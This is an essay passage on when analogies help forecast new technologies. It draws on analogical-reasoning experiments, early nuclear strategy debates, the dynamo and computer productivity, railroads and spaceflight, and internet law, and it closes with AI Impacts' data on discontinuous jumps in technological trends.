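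Bartha objects that Norton's account helps only when the underlying fact is already obvious. Often people are still trying to find that fact, and then Norton gives them no criteria. The objection is fair, but forecasters can still learn from Norton what to look for. Someone who says that a new machine will spread as electricity did should be able to name the fact about both that would make the machine spread that way.

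### The radiation problem

Psychologists have tested how well people use a good analogy when they have one. For *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave University of Michigan students a medical puzzle devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither. One good solution is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they add up only where they meet.

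Some students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all are mined, and any large force would set off the mines. The general splits his army into small groups, which take different roads and arrive together. Gick and Holyoak told these students that the story might contain a hint. Of the 47 who read it, 76 percent proposed all or part of the converging-rays solution, compared with 8 percent of the 50 who read no story.

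Another 45 students read a version in which the general splits his army the same way, but only to put on a parade that the whole country can see, and 49 percent of them found the answer. The two stories describe the general's manoeuvre in almost the same words. The parade story helped less because the general no longer faced a problem like the doctor's, which fits Bartha's view that why a solution works matters more than how it looks.

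Gick and Holyoak found that people can remember a useful analogy without noticing that it applies. They had 27 people memorise three stories, one of them about the fortress, and then gave them the radiation problem. Of the 12 people told that one of the stories might help, 11 solved it, compared with three of the 15 who got no hint. Both groups remembered the fortress story equally well, but 12 of the 15 without the hint said that using the stories had never occurred to them.

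These groups were small, and the effect was weaker when people memorised only the fortress story. In that experiment, 43 percent of 37 people solved the problem without a hint, and 76 percent had solved it after one. Other studies show the same general pattern. In Pedone's (2001) summary of the early studies, about 10 percent of people solve the problem with no story, about 30 percent solve it with one, and roughly another 50 percent solve it after a hint. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, repeated the 1980 experiment and also found that the hint made a significant difference.

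Giving people more than one source case can help them notice an analogy. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, argued that comparing concrete examples lets people extract a general principle, or schema, such as "split a force and let the parts converge". Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) report that among people who read two stories, those who wrote a better statement of the principle solved the new problem more often, presumably because a principle stated without details such as armies and roads is easier to recognise in a medical problem.

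Even a good analogy can have drawbacks. In the experiment with the parade, 28 percent of the students who read no story suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with only 2 percent of those who read about the fortress. One participant in an earlier experiment said he liked his first solution so much that he found it hard to think of others. Gick and Holyoak also tried a story in which the general digs a tunnel under the mines. Eight of the ten people who read this version proposed some kind of operation to clear a path for the rays, compared with 43 percent in the other groups, although the problem says that operating is impossible.

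### Which cases come to mind

In most of these experiments, the researchers supplied the source case. Outside the laboratory, people have to find one in memory, and they seem to search largely by surface likeness. In *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993), people read a large set of stories and later wrote down any that new stories brought to mind. Some new stories shared characters and objects with an old one, while others shared only the underlying relations. The first kind reminded people of the old story more often. But when people judged how well conclusions from one story would apply to another, they relied mainly on shared relations. So people may fail to think of a good analogy that they would recognise if shown it.

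*MAC/FAC* (Forbus, Gentner and Law, 1995) presents a computer model of this pattern. The model first compares the new case quickly and crudely with everything in memory, then examines the structure of the few cases that pass. A case with the right structure but different surface features may be eliminated in the first step.

Gentner (2025) acknowledges in *Analogy* that researchers still argue about how strong this tendency is. Christensen and Schunn (2005) found that people used a helpful case without a hint if they came across it after getting stuck on the problem. They compared this with how often the same people solved problems after an unrelated task. Gick and Holyoak (1980) had also given some people the problem before the story, but found no benefit. Without a hint, 35 percent of those who saw the problem first solved it after reading the story, compared with 41 percent of those who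 read the story first. Being stuck may help people notice some analogies, but apparently not all.

The first comparison people think of for a new technology may be based more on how it looks than on how it works. A chatbot looks like a search engine because both have a box to type in. A clerk who recites citations from memory looks nothing like a chatbot, but would have been a safer comparison for Schwartz, because a careful lawyer would look up that clerk's citations.

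### Three ways to fail

An analogy applies a relation from the source case to the target case. It can fail because the target case lies outside the range in which anyone observed the relation, because the relation differs in the target case, or because a new factor outweighs it.

A pendulum shows how a rule can fail outside the range in which it was learned. A clockmaker who works with small swings will learn that the time a pendulum takes depends on its length and hardly at all on how wide it swings. The pendulum takes about 0.2 percent longer than this rule predicts when it swings 10 degrees to each side, and about 18 percent longer at 90 degrees. Gravity and the equation are the same for both swings, but the clockmaker's rule was an approximation that worked only for narrow ones. He could correct it by measuring wider swings.

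Light from atoms is a case in which the relation itself was different. In the nineteenth century some physicists compared atoms to tuning forks and searched the light they give off for the patterns found in sound. A string that vibrates 100 times a second also produces tones at 200, 300 and 400. But the frequencies of hydrogen's visible light are proportional to

1/4 − 1/n², for n = 3, 4, 5, 6 and so on

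If we call the first frequency 1, the next three are 1.35, 1.51 and 1.60, and the later ones get closer together but stay below 1.8. Quantum theory eventually explained this pattern. An atom gives off light when it drops to a lower energy level, and the frequency depends on the gap between the two levels. The comparison with tuning forks was wrong about what sets the frequencies, so better measurements could not have fixed it.

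Two legal cases of 1932 show how a new factor can outweigh a relation that still holds. In one, the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The company owed her reasonable care, since she had no chance to examine the contents. Courts later applied the same principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse. But in the other 1932 case, the principle did not protect a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. Carelessness can cause injury with a crane as well as with ginger beer, but the workman's knowledge of the danger outweighed that similarity.

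A break in kind occurs only when a relation changes or a new factor dominates, because only then do different causes or relations decide the outcome. Going beyond the observed range is not by itself a break in kind, even if the old rule proves inaccurate there, so a large jump need not spoil an analogy.

Suppose a household replaces a 10-megabit internet connection with one a hundred times as fast. The old rule was that the time to download a film equals its size divided by the connection's speed. A film of 4 gigabytes, or 32,000 megabits, used to take about 53 minutes, and the rule predicts that it will now take 32 seconds. This is correct unless the website cannot send data that fast, in which case the website's speed limits the download. The large increase in connection speed is a reason to check for such a limit, but it doesn't prove that there is one.

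Whether an analogy fails also depends on what one wants to infer from it. The total quantity of a fluid is conserved but that of heat is not, so comparing heat to a fluid misleads anyone who wants to know what happens when two surfaces rub together. But the equations for heat conduction and fluid flow have the same form, so an engineer can still use the comparison to think about heat passing through a wall. This is a problem for Dijkstra, who treated radical novelty as a property of the computer itself. The rule for testing a hammer fails for programs, but the rule that a business should keep copies of important records applies to computer files as well as it did to paper.

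### An illustration with numbers

A simple calculation shows how much a possible break in kind matters. Let h be the chance that the old relation still holds and decides the outcome in the target case. Let a be the share of correct predictions if it does, and b the share if it does not. Then

expected accuracy = h · a + (1 − h) · b

If a = 0.8 and b = 0.2 (invented numbers), the expected accuracy is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 when h is 0.9, and 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38 when h is 0.3. With these values of a and b, the analogy is less accurate on yes-or-no questions than a coin toss, which has an expected accuracy of 0.5, whenever h is below 0.5.

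The result depends heavily on b. If past experience were merely irrelevant to a radical novelty, b would be 0.5 for yes-or-no questions, and accuracy at h = 0.3 would be 0.59, slightly better than tossing a coin. Analogies do worse than chance only if b is below 0.5, which means that people who rely on a broken relation are wrong more often than not. Dijkstra needed this stronger claim to justify telling students to forget what they knew.

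A jump without a break in kind can lower a rather than h, because a rule that worked well in the familiar range may be less accurate outside it. If a drops to 0.6 while h stays at 0.9, the expected accuracy is 0.56. Better measurements of the same relation can then raise a again, whereas after a break in kind people have to find out which causes now operate.

The value of h has to come from outside the formula. Bartha's and Norton's accounts suggest estimating it by asking why the relation held in the source case and whether the same reason applies in the target case. The ease with which people thought of the source case is poor evidence for h, since they may have thought of it only because the two things look alike.

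## How did analogies fare with earlier technologies?

Dijkstra gave the atom bomb as an example of a radical novelty, so it makes a fair test of his claim. If he was right, people who judged the bomb by earlier weapons should have badly misjudged it, and comparisons should have worked better for technologies that changed gradually. We can check this against what people wrote at the time about the bomb, the computer, space travel and the internet.

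### The atom bomb as a larger bomb

After Hiroshima, some officers of the US Army Air Forces told the press that two days of routine raids with ordinary bombs could have done the same damage. They were right, but *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946) pointed out that those raids would have taken at least 500 bombers. With atomic bombs, the same 500 bombers could have destroyed 500 cities like Hiroshima in the same time.

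Brodie still made use of what people knew about ordinary explosives. A blast spreads in all directions, so its energy fills a volume that grows with the cube of the distance. Two blasts do roughly the same damage at the distances where each cubic metre of air holds the same energy. If W is the energy of a blast and r the radius within which it does a given amount of damage, then

r₂ / r₁ = (W₂ / W₁)^(1/3)

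The Hiroshima bomb released about as much energy as 15,000 tons of TNT, or 1,500 times the energy of 10 tons. The radius of destruction grows with the cube root of the energy, so it was only about 11 times as large, and the area about 131 times. Brodie used this rule to show why a bomb a thousand times as powerful would destroy only a hundred times the area. The rule held across such a large increase in energy because a shock wave travels through air in much the same way whatever set it off.

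The arithmetic of air defence did not carry over to atomic bombs. Defenders had protected cities by wearing the attackers down. Brodie took a loss of about 10 percent per raid as the most that a bomber force could normally bear, though he warned readers not to take the figure too literally. A force that loses a tenth of its planes on each raid has 48 percent left after seven raids (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48), and with ordinary bombs it may still have most of its targets left to destroy. With atomic bombs, it can destroy them on the first raid, so shooting down a tenth of the planes no longer decides whether the city survives.

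London's defence against the V-1, a German flying bomb, shows how much better a defence against atomic bombs would have to be. On their best day, 28 August 1944, the British shot down 97 of the 101 V-1s that approached England (96 percent), and only four reached London. If those four had been atomic bombs, Brodie wrote, the survivors would not have considered the record good. For an even chance of stopping all 101, the defenders would have needed about a 99.3 percent chance of stopping each one (the solution to p¹⁰¹ = 0.5, assuming that each interception succeeds or fails independently).

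In October 1945, Admiral Chester Nimitz reassured Americans that others had been able to devise a counter-weapon or a defence for every weapon yet built. Brodie replied that this was bad history. After the First World War, the British thought they had a complete answer to the submarine, but slightly improved German submarines sank more than 23 million gross tons of shipping in the Second. People had grown used to calling a measure an "answer" if it only reduced their losses. "Answer" was a borrowed word of the kind that worried Dijkstra, and it could have done real damage, because a defence that only reduces losses cannot protect a city from atomic bombs.

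Brodie also came close to Dijkstra's strongest claim, that old experience can be worse than useless. American leaders had learned in the Pacific that bombers needed bases near the enemy, a lesson Brodie called "not merely irrelevant but misleading". Flying home and carrying enough bombs to make the trip worthwhile had used up most of a bomber's range. But one atomic bomb was enough to justify a flight, and Brodie thought a government might be willing to sacrifice the plane and its crew. In November 1945 a stripped-down B-29 flew almost 8,200 miles nonstop from Guam to Washington.

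*Implications for Military Policy* (Brodie, 1946) argued that defenders who shot down nine planes in ten would still lose their cities. Brodie then drew the book's best-known conclusion, that a country's best protection was the ability to strike back and that the chief purpose of its armed forces had to be to avert wars instead of winning them. He reached this view by drawing on the past, which Dijkstra would have advised against. He used figures from the recent war on bomber losses, ranges and costs, and checked whether the reason behind each familiar rule still applied.

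### Blackett's objection

Patrick Blackett, a British physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1948, thought Americans were exaggerating the atomic bomb's power. In a 1948 text reprinted in *Studies of War* (Blackett, 1962), he examined the popular belief that America could win a war with Russia quickly and cheaply. According to The Spectator's *Russia and the Bomb* (1948), his military analysis was meant to show that atomic bombs were not an altogether different order of weapon and so did not call for drastically new politics.

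Blackett drew his analogy from the bombing of Germany. The Allies had dropped 1.3 million tons of ordinary bombs on the country, in his view without decisive result, and German war production had kept rising until the summer of 1944. He estimated that about 400 improved atomic bombs would do the same material damage, making each equivalent to 3,250 tons of ordinary bombs. Because Russia was much larger than Germany, he concluded that a decisive attack on it would take thousands of atomic bombs. William Laurence, a *New York Times* reporter, put the number at fifty. He allowed one bomb for each of the forty Soviet cities with more than 200,000 people, plus ten more for the larger cities and the oil fields.

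In *Letter on Blackett's Book*, the journalist Volta Torrey objected to both steps of Blackett's argument. Torrey had helped write the official American survey of the bombing, from which Blackett took his data. The survey had concluded that Allied air power was decisive after all. Attacks on oil plants began in May 1944, and by November the German air force's use of aviation fuel had fallen from 195,000 tons a month to 41,000. Ten plants had made about 80 percent of this fuel, so a few well-chosen targets might have been enough.

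Torrey also doubted that a larger country needs proportionally more bombs. An elephant is many times as big as a mouse, he wrote, but it too has only one heart and can die from a single bullet. This is a good reply to Blackett's rule, but it doesn't show that the Soviet economy had one part it couldn't survive without. Torrey admitted that the German figures might have no relevance to the Soviet Union.

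The tonnage comparison also left out time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raids destroy 5 percent of a country's factories every month and its workers rebuild just as much. After 20 months the bombers have destroyed the equivalent of every factory, yet output has never fallen by more than about 5 percent. If the same damage happens in one day, there are no factories left and few people to rebuild them. Two years before Blackett's book appeared, Brodie wrote that ordinary bombs can also destroy a city, but that the atomic bomb concentrates the violence in time, and he named this as the essential change. Scientific American's *A U. S. Physicist's Reply to Professor Blackett* likewise argued that a sudden air attack on military objectives would be decisive.

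No war has settled this argument, but Blackett may well have been closer to the truth than Laurence about the bombs of the late 1940s. In May 1949 a committee of American officers secretly assessed a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They expected the plan to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent but not to bring about surrender by itself. Hessler, another sceptic outside government, used the same bombing survey in *The A-Bomb Won't Do What You Think!* to argue against relying on nuclear weapons.

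Blackett's comparison became less useful partly because the stockpile of nuclear weapons grew steadily. He had thought thousands would be necessary, but this was no longer an obstacle by the late 1960s, when the United States had about 30,000. The stockpile had grown large enough for America to destroy any country, and no single invention marked the point where his analogy stopped working.

Brodie made a mistake of his own by comparing atomic bombs with TNT. He wrote that a single bomb could in theory contain 20,000 tons of TNT, but that after some forty years the largest held about six tons. He therefore thought an enormous increase in the power of atomic bombs was possible but unlikely. In November 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen device equal to about 10 million tons of TNT, nearly 700 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Brodie had good reasons to expect limits on bombs that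 split heavy atoms, but the new device got much of its power from fusing light ones.

Brodie may also have rejected one analogy too quickly. Some observers hoped that governments could keep the atomic bomb out of war because the armies of the Second World War had hardly used poison gas. Brodie answered that gas was a single case, that soldiers had masks against it, and that commanders thought ordinary bombs at least as effective. These differences were real, but no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Fear of retaliation in kind, which was present in both cases, may have mattered more than the differences. Brodie recognised this fear as the best hope for keeping the bomb out of use, but doubted that it could restrain countries already at war.

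### The dynamo and the computer

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that he could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Companies had spent heavily on computers, but output per hour was growing slowly. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, argued that electricity had also taken decades to raise productivity, so the delay did not show that computers were useless.

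A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. When owners first bought electric motors, they often used them to turn the same shafts and gained little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Builders could then put up lighter, single-storey factories, and managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. But this meant replacing buildings that still had years of use left. Around 1900, almost two decades after Thomas Edison opened his first power stations, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share did not reach half until about 1920, and manufacturing productivity then grew very quickly for a decade.

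David inferred that computers too would pay off once businesses had reorganised around them. Five years later, productivity growth began to rise, consistent with his inference. Output per hour in American business grew by roughly 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995 and by about 3 percent a year from 1995 to 2004. Over nine years, the slower rate raises output per hour by 14 percent and the faster one by 30 percent.

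The prediction was less exact than it looks, because David's comparison doesn't specify which year to count from. Factories needed about 40 years from Edison's power stations to the boom of the 1920s. The computer boom was roughly on time if counted from 1951, when the American government took delivery of its first commercial computer 44 years earlier, but 16 years early if counted from the first microprocessor in 1971. *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer version of the paper, stressed that such transitions are contingent and depend on the path people happen to take, and David did not present the dynamo as a timetable.

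The boom ended after 2004, when growth in output per hour fell back to about 1.5 percent a year. Economists have argued ever since about how much of the boom came from using computers and how much from making them. The history of the dynamo gave good reason to expect a delay, but much less reason to expect a boom of any particular size or length.

Even so, the usefulness of David's analogy is awkward for Dijkstra. Only two years earlier, he had called the computer a radical novelty and said analogies were too shallow to help people understand it. Both could be right because Dijkstra was asking how to reason about a program, where flipping one bit may change everything, while David was asking how soon firms would benefit. The answer to David's question depends on managers, buildings and habits, not on whether the machine behaves continuously. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* explains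 that a new technology may also seem to hurt productivity at first, because firms have to spend money on learning and reorganising before they get more output.

### The railroad and the space programme

NASA sponsored a study of railroads in the 1960s, while it was preparing to send people to the moon. The historian Bruce Mazlish edited the results as *The Railroad and the Space Program* (1965). *The Railroad and the Space Program Revisited* (Launius, 2014) quotes the study's plan, which was to start from the railroad's impact in one area after another and move to an analogy with space. The contributors wrote about business management, politics and the American imagination as well as the economy.

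The economic comparison is attractive because the American government helped start the western railroads. From 1862 it gave the companies public land along their routes and lent them money for each mile of track. The land grants worked because the railroad itself made the land valuable. Suppose, in round numbers, that a ton of wheat sells for $30 in the city and that moving it by wagon costs 20 cents a mile. A farmer 150 miles away then spends the whole price on transport. If a train costs 2 cents a mile, that limit moves out to 1,500 miles. Land that was worth little to a wheat farmer before the railroad could therefore be worth a good deal afterwards.

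The railroad connected places where people already wanted to trade, whereas nobody on the moon had anything to sell or any money to buy with. A 1967 treaty also forbade countries to claim territory there, so no government could give lunar land to a company. Railroads and spaceflight were both expensive ways to cross a frontier, but without demand for trade, that similarity is little evidence that spaceflight would be profitable. The last Apollo crew left the moon in December 1972, and no settlers or freight followed.

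People also disagreed about what the railroad had done. Many believed that the United States could not have grown rich without it. Robert Fogel, one of Mazlish's contributors, had tested this by estimating the cost of moving the same goods by canal, river and wagon. He concluded that without railroads the country would have lost less than 5 percent of its national product in 1890. Other economic historians have questioned his method, but his work gave NASA's readers a reason to ask whether any single invention transforms an economy. An analogy can fail even if the two cases are alike, because people may be wrong about what happened the first time, as Nimitz was about the history of weapons.

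Meanwhile, a profitable business in space was beginning. In April 1965, the same year Mazlish's book came out, a rocket launched the first commercial communications satellite. The satellite carried telephone calls and television pictures across the Atlantic, so it was more like an undersea telegraph cable than a railroad. The psychological research on analogy suggests why people might have overlooked this comparison. A rocket looks like a vehicle, so it reminds people of other vehicles.

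One part of the comparison did prove useful, though it took some forty years. The government had helped private companies build railroads that they then ran as businesses. From 2006, NASA similarly helped pay for private rockets and spacecraft to carry cargo to the International Space Station, and the first of them delivered supplies in 2012. The rocket that SpaceX developed under this programme later launched satellites for paying customers worldwide. *Historical Analogs for the Stimulation of Space Commerce* (Launius, 2014) revisited such precedents for NASA, with case studies of public works and of cooperation between government and business. The comparison carried over because a large public customer can support a private carrier through its unprofitable early years, even where there is no land or settlers.

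### The law of the horse

Lawyers had a similar argument about the internet. Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge, told a conference on cyberspace law that the field should not be a separate subject. Easterbrook (1996), in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, recalled a dean of the University of Chicago's law school who was proud that it offered no course in "The Law of the Horse". Many court cases involve horses, because people buy them, race them and get kicked by them, but a student who read only these cases would learn little about contracts or injuries in general. Easterbrook thought the same was true of computer networks, and that lawyers should learn the general rules and apply them.

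In June 1996 Judge Easterbrook's court decided a dispute over a telephone directory on CD-ROM. The box contained a licence that barred commercial use, but a buyer had put the data on the internet and charged for access. The buyer said he could not have agreed to terms printed inside a sealed box. Easterbrook compared the licence to an airline or concert ticket, which people also pay for before they read the conditions. He ruled that ordinary contract law applied and that the licence was binding. Companies have since sold a great deal of software on similar terms.

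In *The Law of the Horse* (1999), Lawrence Lessig, then a law professor at Harvard, replied that the internet could teach lawyers something general that older cases had hidden. He summed up Easterbrook's view as a belief that judges could work through the everyday problems of a "souped-up telephone". Lessig pointed out that law, social norms, prices and the physical world all control behaviour. On the internet, software largely takes the place of the physical world, and people write that software and can rewrite it.

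His example was the sale of pornography to children. A law against it works fairly well in a shop, because the seller can see the customer and a child cannot easily pass for an adult. Lawmakers never had to write this into the law. On the internet of the 1990s, a seller could not see the customer, so the same law would either fail or force every adult to prove their age. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on sending indecent material to minors online, partly because most websites had no affordable way to check ages.

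The rule for shops later became workable online. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify their visitors' ages, and the majority noted how much the technology had changed. This supports Lessig, because people had restored the missing relation by building software to do the shop assistant's job. It also complicates the view of Dijkstra, who treated the differences between computers and older devices as permanent. Some differences in kind result from how people have designed a system so far, and people can remove them by changing the design.

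The analogy to earlier technology failed even more clearly in libel law. Newspapers are responsible for what they print because their editors choose it. In 1995 a New York court reasoned that Prodigy, an online service, was responsible for a user's message because it screened some of what its users posted. A service that screened nothing would have been safer, since a court had earlier treated one like a bookshop or a library. The newspaper rule depends on an editor who reads everything before it appears, and Prodigy's users were posting about 60,000 messages a day. Congress overrode the decision in February 1996.

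### Eight inferences

The same technology can support both good and bad analogies, so the table sorts inferences rather than technologies. "Abrupt" means that the change was a jump on a measured trend, or that a machine did something no earlier machine could do. The atom bomb was a jump on a measured trend, while spaceflight was a new capability, since nothing had reached orbit before October 1957. Computers and the internet grew very quickly, but mostly without single steps equal to many years of progress.

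| | Analogy sound | Analogy misleading |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradual change** | Computers will raise productivity only after a long delay, as dynamos did. Ordinary contract law will work for software licences. | Websites can keep children out as shops do. An online service that screens messages is responsible for them, as a newspaper is. |
| **Abrupt change** | The radius of an atomic blast grows with the cube root of its energy. Public money can get private rockets started, as it did railroads. | Shooting down a tenth of the bombers on each raid will protect a city. Space travel will pay through freight and land, as railroads did. |

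If Dijkstra's rule were reliable, the sound analogies would all be in the top row and the misleading ones in the bottom row. The clearest counterexamples are the cube-root rule, which held across a 1,500-fold increase in energy, and the newspaper rule, which failed although Prodigy had grown without any sudden jump. Dijkstra could answer that he meant a break in kind, such as the internet, rather than a jump on a trend. But then we can no longer use the speed of change to decide when to distrust an analogy, although his essay said that people could safely stretch old ideas as long as change was slow.

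The even spread in the table depends on which inferences one picks, so it is not evidence that analogies fail half the time. Adding Brodie's comparison with TNT and the Pacific lesson about bases would put four inferences in the bottom right-hand cell. The table also has far too few cases to establish a failure rate. Even if all four analogies in the bottom row had failed, the failure rate for analogies about abrupt changes could still be only 47 percent, since at that rate all four would fail in about one sample in twenty.

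The cases are often famous because somebody turned out to be right. Arms Control Wonk's *Brodie at the Beginning* (2014) concedes that Brodie made some incorrect predictions, but recommends him because nobody was more prescient about the nuclear future. Few people recommend strategists who reasoned just as carefully but were wrong. Many dull comparisons must also have worked so well that nobody wrote about them, such as an engineer's assumption that a new bomber would need runways like the old one.

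Hindsight makes it easier to see which relation mattered. It now seems obvious that a railroad needs customers at both ends and that a shop assistant can see a child, but few people had reason to say so until a case arose where it wasn't true. Predictions published in advance are therefore worth more than later explanations. David's is the best on this count, because the productivity figures still looked bad when he wrote. Brodie worked out the arithmetic of defence within months of Hiroshima, while an admiral and a president were telling Americans that a counter is found for every weapon, though his conclusion has not been tested in a war.

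## How often does technology advance in sudden jumps?

A few famous cases can show that some analogies still hold after an abrupt change, but finding out how common abrupt changes are requires counting the jumps in many measured trends. AI Impacts, a research group, did this between 2015 and 2020 to learn whether artificial intelligence was likely to advance abruptly. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

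### Measuring a jump in years

Ships and superconductors have no common unit of progress, so AI Impacts expresses every jump in years of earlier progress. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an invented example. A trend has been rising by 2 units a year and last stood at 600. Five years later, a new record reaches 800. The old rate would have needed 100 years to add those 200 units, and only 5 years have passed, so the jump is worth 95 years. For any trend that rises in a straight line,

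jump = (new record − last record) / earlier gain per year − years since the last record

Because of the subtraction at the end, a technology that makes no progress for a century and then a century's worth in one step doesn't count as having jumped.

AI Impacts ignored jumps of less than ten years and called those of at least 100 years "large". It called a jump "robust" if a researcher judged it clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. A jump could be large without being robust. In 1876, Rouen Cathedral became the tallest freestanding structure then standing, at 151 metres, less than 4 metres above the previous record. Heights had risen so slowly until then that AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* counts this as a 307-year jump, but the group did not judge it robust.

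The oldest jump that did pass this test is the Pyramid of Djoser, which the Egyptians built around 2650 BC. The calculation starts with a structure 5 metres tall in about 10,000 BC and one 13 metres tall in about 4000 BC. The pyramid is 62.5 metres tall. If heights had been growing by a constant percentage each year, then

jump = 6,000 · ln(62.5 / 13) / ln(13 / 5) − 1,350 ≈ 8,500 years

AI Impacts calculates that the pyramid came about 9,000 years early. This is the time heights would have taken to grow from 13 metres to 62.5 at the old exponential rate, minus the 1,350 years since the previous record. If heights had instead been rising in a straight line, by 8 metres every 6,000 years, the pyramid would have come about 36,000 years early. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a summary of the project by its lead researcher, gives 7,000 years for the rise from 5 to 13 metres,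 which would increase the two figures to about 10,200 and 42,000 years.

The height of the earlier record is also uncertain. Grace notes that the 13-metre structure, the Anu Ziggurat, seems to have supported a temple of about the same height. If the previous record was 26 metres, the jump shrinks to about 1,800 years on the constant-percentage trend. These numbers are too rough to take literally, but all of them are far above the 100-year threshold for a large jump.

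### The ten large, robust jumps

AI Impacts found ten events that caused a large, robust jump in at least one trend.

| Event | What the trend measures | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | about 9,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
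| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Highest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of passengers and of weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | about 130 |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Power of an explosive for its weight | about 7,000 |
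| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

Some of these jumps depend on what the researchers chose to measure. AI Impacts measured how fast a 140-character message could cross the Atlantic, and on that measure the first transatlantic telegraph cable was two thousand years ahead of the earlier trend. But the cable needed 16 hours to send 98 words, while the fastest ships crossed in a little more than a week. Grace points out that a ship would still have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words.

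The ten events account for 14 jumps, because the pyramid counts in three height trends, and the *Great Eastern* and the flight count in two trends each. These jumps fall in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32 percent. If we include smaller and less certain jumps, the total rises to 88, and 20 of the 38 trends have at least one.

Large, robust jumps are rare. The average trend had about a 0.1 percent chance of one in any given year, and at that rate the chance over a century is about 10 percent. Yet these jumps accounted for about 14 percent of all progress in the average trend, and about 38 percent in the trends that had at least one. A rare jump can contribute this much if it is big enough. For example, if a trend gains one unit a year for 1,000 years and then 163 units in a single step, that step accounts for 14 percent of its progress.

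The 0.1 percent figure is an average across trends that gives short records as much weight as long ones. When AI Impacts pooled the years from all the trends, it got a rate of about 0.02 percent, because a few trends begin with thousands of years for which hardly any data exist. The annual rate therefore depends heavily on how far back the count starts.

### Jumps and changes of rate

Progress also sped up or slowed down sharply in 15 of the trends. In 14 of these, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace therefore suggests expecting further fast progress after a jump, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

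Some of the overlap may come from the method. Suppose a trend that has gained one unit a year begins to gain ten. If nobody sets another record for five years, the next one will be 50 units higher. That would have taken 50 years at the old rate, so it counts as a jump of 45 years. With a record every year, the first step would be a jump of only nine years, too small to count, even though the technology is improving at the same rate. AI Impacts also generally waited for the third record at a faster pace before treating that pace as a new trend, so a change of rate could first register as one or two jumps.

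The rate of progress can also change with little sign of a jump. Land speed records had been rising by about 1.8 miles per hour each year, but around the time of the first jet-powered cars they began rising by 164 miles per hour each year. No single car was more than ten years ahead of the trend over the record's whole history.

A sudden jump does not always lead to faster progress. Within about a century of Djoser's reign, the Egyptians had built a pyramid 146.5 metres tall, but nobody built anything taller until Lincoln Cathedral, almost four thousand years later.

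### The choice of curve

The *Great Eastern* had about six times the volume of any other ship afloat when Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched it in 1858. AI Impacts had no long data series for ships in general, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's largest warships. This is a reasonable substitute, since the largest ship three years earlier, a passenger liner, was only slightly bigger than the largest warship. If the warships were growing by a constant percentage each year, the *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead of the trend in tonnage and 407 years ahead in weight.

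But warships had been growing faster than that. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* found that a hyperbola fits their tonnage well:

tonnage = (1 / (c · year + d))^(1/3)

The constants are c and d, and c is negative, so the bottom of the fraction shrinks each year. It reaches zero in about 1869, when the formula predicts a ship of infinite size. Since the curve passes through every possible size before then, no ship launched in 1858 could be more than 11 years early. This reduces the jump from 416 years to 11, and the jump in weight from 407 years to about 13.

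The hyperbola fits the years before 1858 well, but extending it would have predicted much bigger ships within a decade. Shipbuilders actually took about forty years to surpass the *Great Eastern*. A low figure for the jump therefore does not mean that people at the time could have forecast it.

Nuño Sempere, in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, independently measured the same ship by its length, 211 metres. He put the jump at about 40 years because no passenger ship was longer until 1899. His figure measures how long other ships took to catch up, while AI Impacts' figure measures how long the old trend would have taken to reach that size.

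The size of a jump can depend even more on where the earlier trend starts than on its shape. The Eiffel Tower reached 300 metres in 1889, when the record was 169.3 metres. Among the tallest structures ever built, heights had risen from 5 metres to 169.3 in almost 12,000 years, or about 1.4 centimetres a year, which put the tower nearly 10,000 years ahead of the trend. The trend is different for the tallest structure standing at any one time, because some medieval spires had collapsed. That record rose from 147.3 metres to 169.3 in the ten years before 1884, or 2.2 metres a year. At that rate, the tower's extra 131 metres would have taken 59 years. Five years had passed since the last record, so the tower was 54 years ahead.

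For the record time for a trip around the world, Sempere found that the size of a jump depends on whether the earlier trend is measured in days or percentages. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was about one year ahead of the trend if the record was falling by a fixed amount of time each year, and 27.5 years ahead if it was falling by a fixed percentage. The second assumption is more sensible, since a record that keeps falling by a fixed amount will eventually drop below zero.

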